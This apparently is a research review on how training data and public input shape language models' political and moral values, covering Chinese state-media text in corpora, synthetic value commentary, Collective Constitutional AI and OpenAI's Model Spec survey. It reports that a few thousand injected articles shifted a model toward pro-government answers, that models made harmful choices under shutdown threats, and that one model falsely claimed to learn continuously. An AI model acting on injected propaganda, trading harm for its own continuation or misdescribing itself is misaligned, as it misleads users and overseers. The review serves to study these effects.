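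In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued training small language models on partisan news and social media posts, and the models' answers to political questions shifted with the text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this and related work as showing that training can slightly change a model's political leaning. Researchers have reported much larger effects in some later experiments.

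### Scripted news from China

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripted articles to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 of these articles, along with 198,872 from an app that distributes officially approved news, and looked for copies in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public web corpus. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the collected articles. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the copied text.

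To measure the effect of such text, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta whose training data included little Chinese. They trained separate versions on the scripted articles, on other state-controlled Chinese news from the same dates and on the same topics, and on random Chinese CulturaX pages that matched neither. They then gave each version standard post-training in English. They asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China and measured how often its answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A rate of 50% would mean no change. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the rate was almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less.

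Two sources on the same subject can lead a model to express different opinions. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the version of the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on random web pages called it autocratic. The difference between the first two matters most for anyone choosing sources, because scripted articles and other state-controlled news cover the same events in the same language.

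The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable, but not by how much. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that the 6,400 articles may have been a large part of what it learned about politics in that language. A model trained on more Chinese text would probably shift less. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they caution that they don't know how closely the experiment imitates the training of commercial models.

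With commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who saw the answers without labels, judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the rate was about half. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models also tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and languages differ in other ways, but it suggests that a group that adds a language to improve coverage may also add the views of whoever controls the press in that language.

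### Political text in English corpora

Ceron and colleagues examined the text used to train the open models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, 2.6 to 1 in the Pile, and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for Olmo 3's post-training.

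They also scored each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the formula

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 70 documents support a larger welfare state and 30 oppose it, their stance score is (70 − 30)/100, or 0.4. Each model's answers were scored on the same scale, from −1 to 1. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation between the documents' scores and the models' scores was 0.88, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together.

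This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation rests on eight issues. The stances of the four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model.

The Pile and Falcon 2's corpus lean the same way on the issues, even though the Pile combines sources that its developers picked by hand and Falcon 2's corpus is a filtered web crawl. The corpora differ more in how strongly they lean, and Olmo 3's differs from the other two on foreign policy and the economy. Swapping one general English corpus for another would probably have little effect on a model's politics.

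A group that wanted to change a model's values could concentrate on a small part of the training text, since only 4.5–6.2% of the documents in these corpora lean left or right. In Olmo 3's main corpus, deleting left-leaning documents that make up 1.7% of the total would leave equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend this, and they didn't test how it would affect a model.

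### Text written to teach values

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested a more direct method. They wrote a list of principles for an AI assistant, called a constitution, and had a language model comment on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each comment responds in the first person to the text before it and cites relevant articles of the constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and add 0.55% to the corpus.

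The team trained several 3-billion-parameter models, varying whether and when the training data included the comments, then gave all of them the same post-training. One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model trained on comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them.

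Timing mattered, since a model that saw the same comments only in the last stage of pretraining did no better on the dilemmas than the plain model. The team also trained a model that learned nothing from the documents rated harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. Its priorities were much the same as the plain model's, favoring learning and creativity, while the models with comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first. In this experiment, adding a small amount of text with a clear moral view changed the model's values more than excluding ten times as much objectionable text.

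The effect was also much weaker in smaller models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, gained only about 2 points over the plain model. A community that tested its data choices on a model this small could easily conclude that they didn't affect the model's values.

In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) wanted to change how models treat nature without telling them what to value. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers into 934 documents about how people, ecosystems and AI systems depend on one another. Adding some general text brought the corpus to 12 million tokens. They continued training five open models on versions of it, then tested them in scenarios where the pressure to cause ecological damage increased in steps, ending with a threat to shut the model down.

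In one test, the model divided a quota between a harmful and a harmless source. In the other, it picked from a list of options, and the table summarizes its harmful choices across all levels of pressure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmful quota decisions before | After | Harmful choices from a list before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.545 | 0.236 |
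| Qwen 3.6 27B | 105 of 300 | 3 of 300 | 0.555 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11 of 300 | 0 of 297 | 0.209 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 109 of 300 | 85 of 300 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| Phi-4 | 52 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 0.418 | 0.373 |

Training reduced harmful decisions in every row, but how much depended heavily on the test. Phi-4 improved greatly on the quotas and hardly at all on the lists, while Qwen 3 30B showed the reverse pattern. Llama had a perfect score on the quotas but still made harmful choices in 64% of the irreversible list scenarios at the two highest pressure levels.

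Northen and Wang also built a control corpus of the same size and style, with the ecological content removed. They compared the two corpora on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, using 40 scenarios that each had an option that was good for people, nature and the AI system alike. The original model found this option in 22 scenarios, the model trained on ecological text in 33, and the model trained on the control text in 17. The ecological content seems to have caused the improvement, although this was a single run with few scenarios.

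In a last test, Qwen 3.6 27B played a risk analyst who had to decide whether to finance 27 destructive building and fishing projects. Without pressure, the original model rejected 99% of them and the trained one 74%. Under a threat of shutdown for missing a financing target, the original rejected 16% and the trained one 72%. Someone who tested the models only without pressure would have concluded that the training made the model less protective of nature. The trained model also invented facts more often than the original and was more reluctant to approve sound projects.

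### What lasts through post-training

Developers post-train nearly every model that the public uses, so an effect that disappears during post-training hardly matters to users. Northen and Wang apparently started from models that had already been post-trained, so their results provide little evidence about whether the effect would survive it. A developer who added Northen and Wang's text before post-training might get a weaker effect.

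In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the pro-government shift lasted through post-training. But that post-training was in English and probably had little to do with Chinese politics. A developer who noticed the shift could try to correct it with training examples on that subject.

Minder and colleagues found that the effect of the values their models learned in pretraining depended on post-training. Their post-training answers were written in the same voice as the comments and followed the same constitution. When they used ordinary answers to the same questions instead, the advantage on the moral dilemmas mostly did not appear. A community that shaped only the pretraining corpus could therefore lose influence if the developer's post-training did not take its choices into account.

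But post-training didn't supply all of the values. After the team removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution, the model with comments from the start still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the plain model never did. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% also made little difference to results on the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry weakened the values of all the models, but those that had seen comments from the start still scored higher than the others.

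Olmo 3, an ordinary model, shows a similar pattern. Ceron and colleagues found that it leaned the same way on the policy issues before and after post-training. Its post-training data has less political text than its pretraining corpus, but what it has is more one-sided. The model's leanings may therefore come from both stages.

The amounts of text in these experiments were small. Waight and colleagues saw a large shift after a few thousand articles, though these came at the end of pretraining, and the comments by Minder and colleagues took up 0.55% of their corpus. The same share of ROOTS would be about 8.9 GB. BigScience added 0.2 GB by widening Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages and up to 44 GB by widening Hindi and Urdu, so its discussions added enough text to change a model's values in principle. But participants chose most of that text for its language, and ordinary Bengali or Tamil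 pages don't contain arguments for one set of principles on every tenth page.

### BLOOM's bias and toxicity scores

If BigScience's choices affected values, the effect should appear in BLOOM. Its developers tested it with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. For example, "Women can't drive" expresses a stereotype, while "Men can't drive" does not. They asked BLOOM which sentence in each pair was more likely or realistic, using a revised English set and a French one. A score of 50 means no preference for the stereotype.

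| Type of stereotype | Pairs | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 115 | 53.82 | 53.01 |
| Gender | 321 | 51.17 | 51.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 196 | 51.05 | 52.22 |
| Ethnicity or color | 460 | 50.05 | 50.48 |
| Sexual orientation | 91 | 50.00 | 49.90 |
| Nationality | 253 | 49.25 | 48.49 |
| Disability | 66 | 48.49 | 49.16 |
| All types, including others | 1,677 | 49.78 | 50.61 |

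The English average is about four pairs from an even split, and the French average is about ten pairs from it. Even for religion, where BLOOM's preference was strongest, the English score is only about four pairs above half.

These scores could mean that BLOOM has little bias, but a model that picked at random would also score 50. BLOOM had no post-training, and Ceron and colleagues found that such models follow instructions poorly and give weak, inconsistent answers about politics. An even split is therefore hard to interpret without a check that the model can do the task, such as pairs in which one sentence is obviously false.

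BLOOM's developers also caution that the revised CrowS-Pairs fixes only some of the flaws other researchers had found in the original. The designers of the original had validated it for models that, unlike BLOOM, fill in missing words. BLOOM's developers recommend using other measures of bias and testing in all of the model's languages, though very little material exists for such tests. They add that because BLOOM's training text was carefully selected, the model may capture some varieties of language better than other models do, which could help to legitimize those varieties over others.

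On HELM, a broad set of English tests from Stanford University, BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, average for bias, and slightly more toxic than average. The fairness tests check whether a model stays accurate when, for instance, the text switches to African American English, and the toxicity tests measure how often it writes offensive text.

BigScience's decisions might explain each of these results, but so might BLOOM's size, languages and training, which also differed from those of the other models. Participants kept their word lists for pornographic spam narrow to avoid deleting text by minority groups, which might have made BLOOM fairer. They also decided that filters should remove only text that nobody had written for human readers, which might have left more offensive pages in the corpus. If the scores had been reversed, someone could have found decisions to explain those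 too. Retraining BLOOM on a version of ROOTS filtered with a broad blocklist like C4's would show whether the narrow word lists made any difference.

### BLOOM and surveys of moral views

Researchers can also look for an effect by comparing models with opinion surveys. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 kinds of behavior are, including divorce and cheating on taxes. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences such as "In Germany, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Germany, divorce is never justifiable", and calculated which one the model assigned a higher probability. They then correlated the results with the survey averages.

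For the full BLOOM model, the correlation was −0.048, indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o scored 0.504, but the researchers had to ask it for a number directly because OpenAI doesn't release the model's probabilities. They warn against comparing scores across the two methods. Among the models tested in the same way as BLOOM, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.440 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored −0.329.

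BLOOM's broad range of languages thus didn't give it an advantage on this test, but the test has problems. The smallest GPT-2 model, an English model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, scored 0.210, well above BLOOM and Llama 3.3. It seems unlikely that GPT-2 reflects moral views in 55 countries more accurately than models hundreds of times its size. The researchers also replaced missing survey answers with 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If those zeros entered the averages, countries where many people skipped a question would look stricter than they are.

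An earlier study, *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024), appears to contradict this result. It reported that BLOOM did best of the four model families tested. However, because the full model needed too much computing power, the study used BLOOMZ-560M, a version about 300 times smaller that had been further trained on instructions. Its success may be due more to that training than to ROOTS. Mohammadi and colleagues say that they can't separate the effects of size, instruction training and data in their own comparison either.

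The method also measures only whether a model can predict what people in a country think. A model could describe Nigerian views on divorce accurately and still give a Nigerian user advice that reflects American views, though the reverse is also possible. Even a high correlation would therefore not have shown that community data changed the judgments BLOOM makes when nobody mentions a country.

*Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) came closer to ordinary use by comparing six models with Latin American users on 54 questions about the region. One model, a smaller version of BLOOM with 7 billion parameters, wrongly expressed happiness that the United States was part of Latin America. BigScience had held a session to find Latin American sources in Spanish, but this evidently didn't prevent the mistake. The study mostly compared vocabulary, sentiment and similarity of wording, so it gives little evidence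 about values.

### Regional models and local opinion

Developers in several countries have built models for their own languages. If text in local languages carries local values, these models should agree with local opinion more than global models do. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models built for India and six global models.

They first placed the models on an existing map of national values based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. No model fell in India's quarter of the map. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was farther from India than the average American respondent.

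They then took 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree and compared the models' answers with the answers from national surveys in both countries. Their measure is

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The similarities run from 0 to 1. If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.5 to India's and 0.6 to the US's, and the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, the tilt is (0.5 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or −0.25. A model that matched India perfectly would have a tilt of 1, and one that matched the US perfectly would have a tilt of −1.

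None of the Indian models leaned significantly toward India with ordinary prompts. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, had a tilt of about −0.22, farther toward the US than Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from. When asked whether military rule is a good way to govern, 53% of Indian respondents chose one of the two favorable answers, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad", although only 63% of Americans chose that answer. So part of the mismatch arises because the model's answers vary much less than either population's, which would keep it from matching a divided country whichever answer it favored.

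The Indian models weren't better at answering questions about Indian customs either. The table shows how often they answered questions about each country correctly, compared with the global models they started from.

| Global model and its Indian version | Indian questions before | After | US questions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Gajendra | 57% | 45% | 69% | 59% |
| Llama 2 7B and Airavata | 57% | 52% | 69% | 70% |
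| Gemma 7B and Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% | 82% | 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B and Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% | 92% | 87% |

Agarwal and colleagues report most of these changes as statistically significant, but they used only 46 questions about India and 20 about the US. They asked each question 120 times with the answers in different orders, which gives a precise score on those questions but little evidence of how a model would do on others. Sarvam-M's two-point drop is equivalent to about one of the 46 questions about India. Further training on Indian languages doesn't seem to have produced a clear gain.

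The study also had 115 Indian participants write short texts, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions introduced Westernized or exoticized descriptions of Indian culture, so the poor results are less likely to be a quirk of multiple-choice tests.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in pretraining. That would fit Minder and colleagues' finding that data added late in training had little effect on a model's values, but neither study tested this explanation on Indian models. Translated English text or post-training copied from global models could also be responsible.

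The Indian models are also a poor test of community governance. They were selected for their languages and intended users, and the study doesn't compare how their developers chose the data. There don't seem to be comparable studies of the values of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, or Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. A useful study would compare two models for the same region, one trained on data chosen by local groups and the other on data that a developer collected in the same languages.

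### How large a difference has to be

People's answers to value surveys depend on the wording. *LKValues* (2026) reports that many respondents in a pilot survey in Sri Lanka said "political freedom" was not very important, but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation involving it. The researchers concluded that the term was unfamiliar. A model that matched the answers to the direct question would have learned a misleading picture of Sri Lankan values.

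Models are sensitive to wording in similar ways. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 critique that found results change with question format and that agreement with a culture on one dimension doesn't predict agreement on others. Telling a model to answer from a culture's perspective also produced erratic answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that an earlier robustness study dealt with tests that have a scoring key, such as the Political Compass. That study didn't cover the problems of comparing a model with population survey data.

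Ceron and colleagues tried to average out these effects. They used six versions of each political statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled each combination 30 times, which gives 2,160 answers per statement. If a model agrees with both a statement and its negation, the two answers cancel out, so a habit of agreeing isn't counted as an opinion.

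The language a model is tested in can affect its answers as much as training does. GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than its answers in English 75% of the time. Waight and colleagues produced a similar rate, almost 80%, by training Llama 2 on scripted news. A researcher who tested a community's model in Yoruba and a company's model in English could easily mistake the effect of the language for an effect of the training data.

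Agarwal and colleagues measured smaller shifts in India. Putting the questions in Hindi, or telling the model to answer as an average Indian, changed the tilt of the Indian models by 0.02 to 0.06 on average. Two models leaned toward India when the whole prompt was in Hindi, but only by 0.07 and 0.04. A difference between two models of less than about 0.1 on this scale could therefore come from the prompt alone.

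The software that runs a model can change its score. Northen and Wang found that the harmful-choice score of the unmodified Qwen 3 30B fell from 0.250 to 0.196 after a software library was updated, so they compare models only when the rest of the setup is the same.

The number of questions sets another limit. If two models each choose one of two answers about half the time, chance alone will usually keep the difference between their scores within

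margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) × 100 ≈ 139 / √*n* percentage points

where *n* is the number of questions. The margin is about 20 points for 46 questions, 8 for 300 and 3.4 for the 1,677 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs. A model that scored anywhere from about 46 to 53 on the English pairs would thus be hard to distinguish from BLOOM. The margin is smaller when both models answer the same questions and tend to agree on them, but it grows if many of the questions are near copies of one another.

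The 18-point difference between the models with and without comments exceeds this margin on any test with more than about 60 questions. But the formula doesn't account for differences between training runs, and Minder and colleagues don't report repeating theirs with other seeds. They did train a second model with the comments included from the start and again at the end. It improved similarly, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance.

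On a test with a few hundred questions, a difference of less than about ten points between a community's model and a developer's is hard to trust. A larger difference deserves more confidence if it has the same direction across several wordings, answer orders and languages, and if it reappears when researchers retrain both models.

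## Collective Constitutional AI as a controlled test of public input

Developers seldom train two models that differ only in whose views shaped the training data. The AI company Anthropic did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology. About a thousand Americans helped write rules for a chatbot, and the team trained one model with those rules and another with Anthropic's own (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

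Both models learned their rules through Constitutional AI, a form of post-training. Each model produces pairs of answers to prompts, and an AI system judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle from a written constitution. Training on these judgments makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer the judge preferred.

Participants therefore influenced the training data only indirectly, and only in post-training. They had no say in the pretraining corpus, which was the same for both models. They also didn't deliberate, because they could vote on one another's statements but couldn't reply to them, so the experiment can't show what discussion would have added. It still comes closer to a direct test than anything BigScience or Masakhane did, since it followed people's choices through to a model's answers and had a comparison model.

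### From votes to principles

The team recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after moderation.

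Polis also sorts people into opinion groups by placing those who vote alike near one another on a map and dividing the map into clusters. It found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why.

They ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with statement *s*:

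GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A, *s*) × *P*(agree | group B, *s*)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the cutoff for the constitution was 0.723. Suppose 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so it just misses the cutoff, although about 86% of all participants agree with it. The table compares it with two other statements.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Score | Result |
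|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | Dropped |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 100% | 50% | 82% | 0.50 | Dropped |

A simple majority vote would have kept all three. Group-aware consensus favors statements with similar support across groups, so a statement that splits the smaller group fails even if everyone in the larger group likes it.

The cutoff has three decimal places, but a single vote could move a statement across it. If participants spread their votes evenly, each of the 275 statements received about 140 votes, roughly 50 of them from group B. At 80% support, 40 of those 50 people agreed. If 41 had agreed, the score would have been 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.74, and the statement would have entered the constitution.

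### Decisions the researchers made

The team admitted only people who had recently talked or read about generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter attracted more spam. The resulting rules might therefore be a better fit for people who follow the technology than for those who don't.

The researchers also wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what kind of rule they wanted, and based seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since participants soon had many other statements to vote on. But at least nine of the 21 are recognizable in the final public constitution, some almost word for word, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for them, so their inclusion doesn't prove that the researchers swayed the result, but the seeds probably account for some of the similarity between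 the two constitutions.

Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or irrelevant. For example, they removed as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model couldn't do. The paper doesn't break down the removals by reason, so we can't tell how many of the 852 removed statements expressed a view that nobody else submitted.

Huang and colleagues also chose where to cut off the ranking. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and added the top-ranked public statements until the public constitution also had 95. This made the two easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail, but the number was not based on how many rules the public wanted. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that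 is most respectful". This left 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, collected 495 candidate rules from earlier research. It then discarded the public constitution because researchers had modified the participants' wording, but kept the 20 original statements that participants had agreed with most and the 20 they had disagreed with most.

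Huang and colleagues disclose these decisions and published the votes, so anyone can repeat the selection with another cutoff. Two or three people did the splitting and merging independently, then settled their differences by consensus. But testing whether other reasonable decisions would have produced a different model requires more training runs.

### What the public asked for

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality and asked for answers that were easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behavior, whereas Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behavior.

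Anthropic's constitution had four principles instructing the judge to avoid answers that might offend people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. The public constitution had none, although the researchers had offered participants a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. All the voters lived in the US, so public input produced a constitution narrower than Anthropic's in this respect.

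Participants also endorsed rules with side effects they may not have foreseen. One principle favored the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it declined to tell a very scary story about death. Another favored answers that showed learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", while the model with Anthropic's constitution correctly said that it didn't learn from new experiences. A discussion might have caught both problems, since a participant who liked horror stories could have pointed out the first, and one who knew how chatbots work could have pointed out the second. Showing people examples of a rule's effects, an improvement Huang and colleagues suggest, might also have worked.

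### How the two models differed

The table shows the scores of the two models and of Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product of the time. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last two rows are Elo scores, which rate models by people's choices between pairs of answers, with Claude Instant set at zero.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
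|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Public input had essentially no effect on knowledge or mathematics, which is what we'd expect from rules about conduct.

The last row is confusing because Huang and colleagues label it "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness, then write that raters found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful". They most likely meant slightly more harmless. If the table's label is right, the result favors the public model instead. Either way, the difference is small, since 22 Elo points correspond to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it only just significant. With 500 direct comparisons between the two models, chance alone could move the win rate by about four percentage points in either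 direction.

The clearest result came from BBQ, a test of social bias in which a model answers questions about short passages that don't contain the answer. For example, a passage might mention two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, followed by the question of which one was less capable. The model should reply that it can't tell, but a biased model tends to pick the answer that fits the stereotype. The public model had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability.

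Huang and colleagues connect that drop to the principle about people with disabilities. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the other eight dimensions, because Anthropic's constitution also had several principles against discrimination. Another possibility is that the public's emphasis on sticking to facts made the model more willing to admit when a passage didn't contain the answer.

A similar tendency appeared on OpinionQA, which uses questions from US opinion surveys to measure how closely a model's answers resemble those of different political groups. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Changing the constitution didn't move the model toward liberals or conservatives relative to each other. Huang and colleagues think the public model scored lower because it more often declined to give an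 opinion.

Public input made the model worse by the standard of OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans. But participants had asked for a balanced assistant, which OpinionQA does not measure. An assistant that withholds its opinion on abortion may be closer to what they wanted than one that answers like the average American.

### Differences in refusals

The public model was more likely to answer some questions that sounded controversial but had a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims". On climate change, both models declined to judge, but the public model then described the scientific consensus.

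The public model also engaged more with requests for moral judgment. Asked "Should we ban dogfights to the death?", it answered with a firm yes, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution apologized and offered to change the subject. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to that constitution, which explicitly discouraged answers that sounded condescending or accusatory.

These examples show what kinds of difference can occur but not how often, because two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they expected to draw different answers. In another example, they asked each model whether it agreed with a principle about withholding uncertain information. The public model agreed, and the other denied having principles. That principle began as one of the researchers' own seed statements, so the example shows that a constitution can influence a model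 but is only weak evidence that the public did.

### Whether public input caused the difference

Huang and colleagues gave both models the same pretraining, human feedback, training settings, prompts and seeds, and changed only the constitution. This rules out most of the alternative explanations that make BLOOM hard to compare with other models.

"Collective Constitutional AI" reports only one model for each constitution, so it doesn't measure how much the scores vary between runs. Using the same seeds doesn't solve this, because different constitutions lead to different judgments, and the two runs then learn from different data. The nine lower bias scores aren't separate confirmations either, because they all come from the same two models. One chance difference in how readily a model answers that it can't tell could lower all nine scores at once.

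The comparison with Claude Instant is a reason for caution. Anthropic trained it with the same constitution as the standard model but added features for its product, and it was no more biased than the public model on three of the nine dimensions. On those three, the added features apparently reduced bias at least as much as the public's principles did.

The constitutions also differed in form. The public one was longer, less repetitive and more positively worded. Anthropic employees could have written 75 positive principles without consulting anyone, and a model trained on them might have scored just as well on BBQ. To credit the public with the improvement, we'd need to know that its ideas mattered, and not just how the researchers presented them.

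However, the experiment may have understated the effect of public input. The team trained both models on the same harmful prompts, although the public also cared about other matters. If none of those prompts led to two answers that differed in accessibility, the accessibility principle would not have affected the judge's choices. Huang and colleagues say prompts tailored to the public constitution might have worked better.

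### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a legal commentary, concludes that Anthropic proved that public constitution-writing is technically feasible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, finds that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people in early 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public input into rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

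OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the model had already learned from human preference data, so its rankings might have matched nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the answers without it.

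Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model then checked against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as participants' wish for the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method is harder to scale.

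OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. It acknowledges that people judged each case in isolation, and that bigger changes would first require more time for deliberation.

The survey changed OpenAI's rules, but the company hasn't reported how much those changes altered a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from several departments approve the final text and that the company's models don't yet fully follow it. A change suggested by the public could therefore pass the review and still have little effect on what users see. Anthropic's experiment involved a similar number of people and didn't aim to change rules permanently, but it gives much better evidence about behavior because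 Anthropic trained a comparison model.

OpenAI also used the participants' comments to build a measuring tool. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the comments into lists of criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, for instance, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. When 982 people judged new answers to 140 of the prompts, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the group's average ranking on about three quarters of the pairs.

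These results suggest that written criteria capture some of what people want and can help predict their reactions to new answers. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing GPT-5 models but not to train one. The lowest score went to an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests, so the scores reflect a difference that OpenAI created in training.

### Larger collections of preferences

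Public input can also enter training as ratings of answers rather than written principles. Most such ratings come from a small pool of workers, but for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so developers can see whose preferences they are training on.

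The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. On average, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, they averaged 54 and disagreed widely.

Recruiting more varied people is not enough if they all choose from similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among answers that researchers at Meta had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Then 21 language models wrote their own answers to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and favored self-expression, and only 41% of participants' preferences fell within the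 range the models covered.

Suppose someone grieving a death asks a chatbot for comfort. A religious person might want an answer that mentions faith, but if all four answers are secular, their ratings can only show which secular answer they disliked least. A model trained on a million such ratings would learn nothing about how people would rate a religious one.

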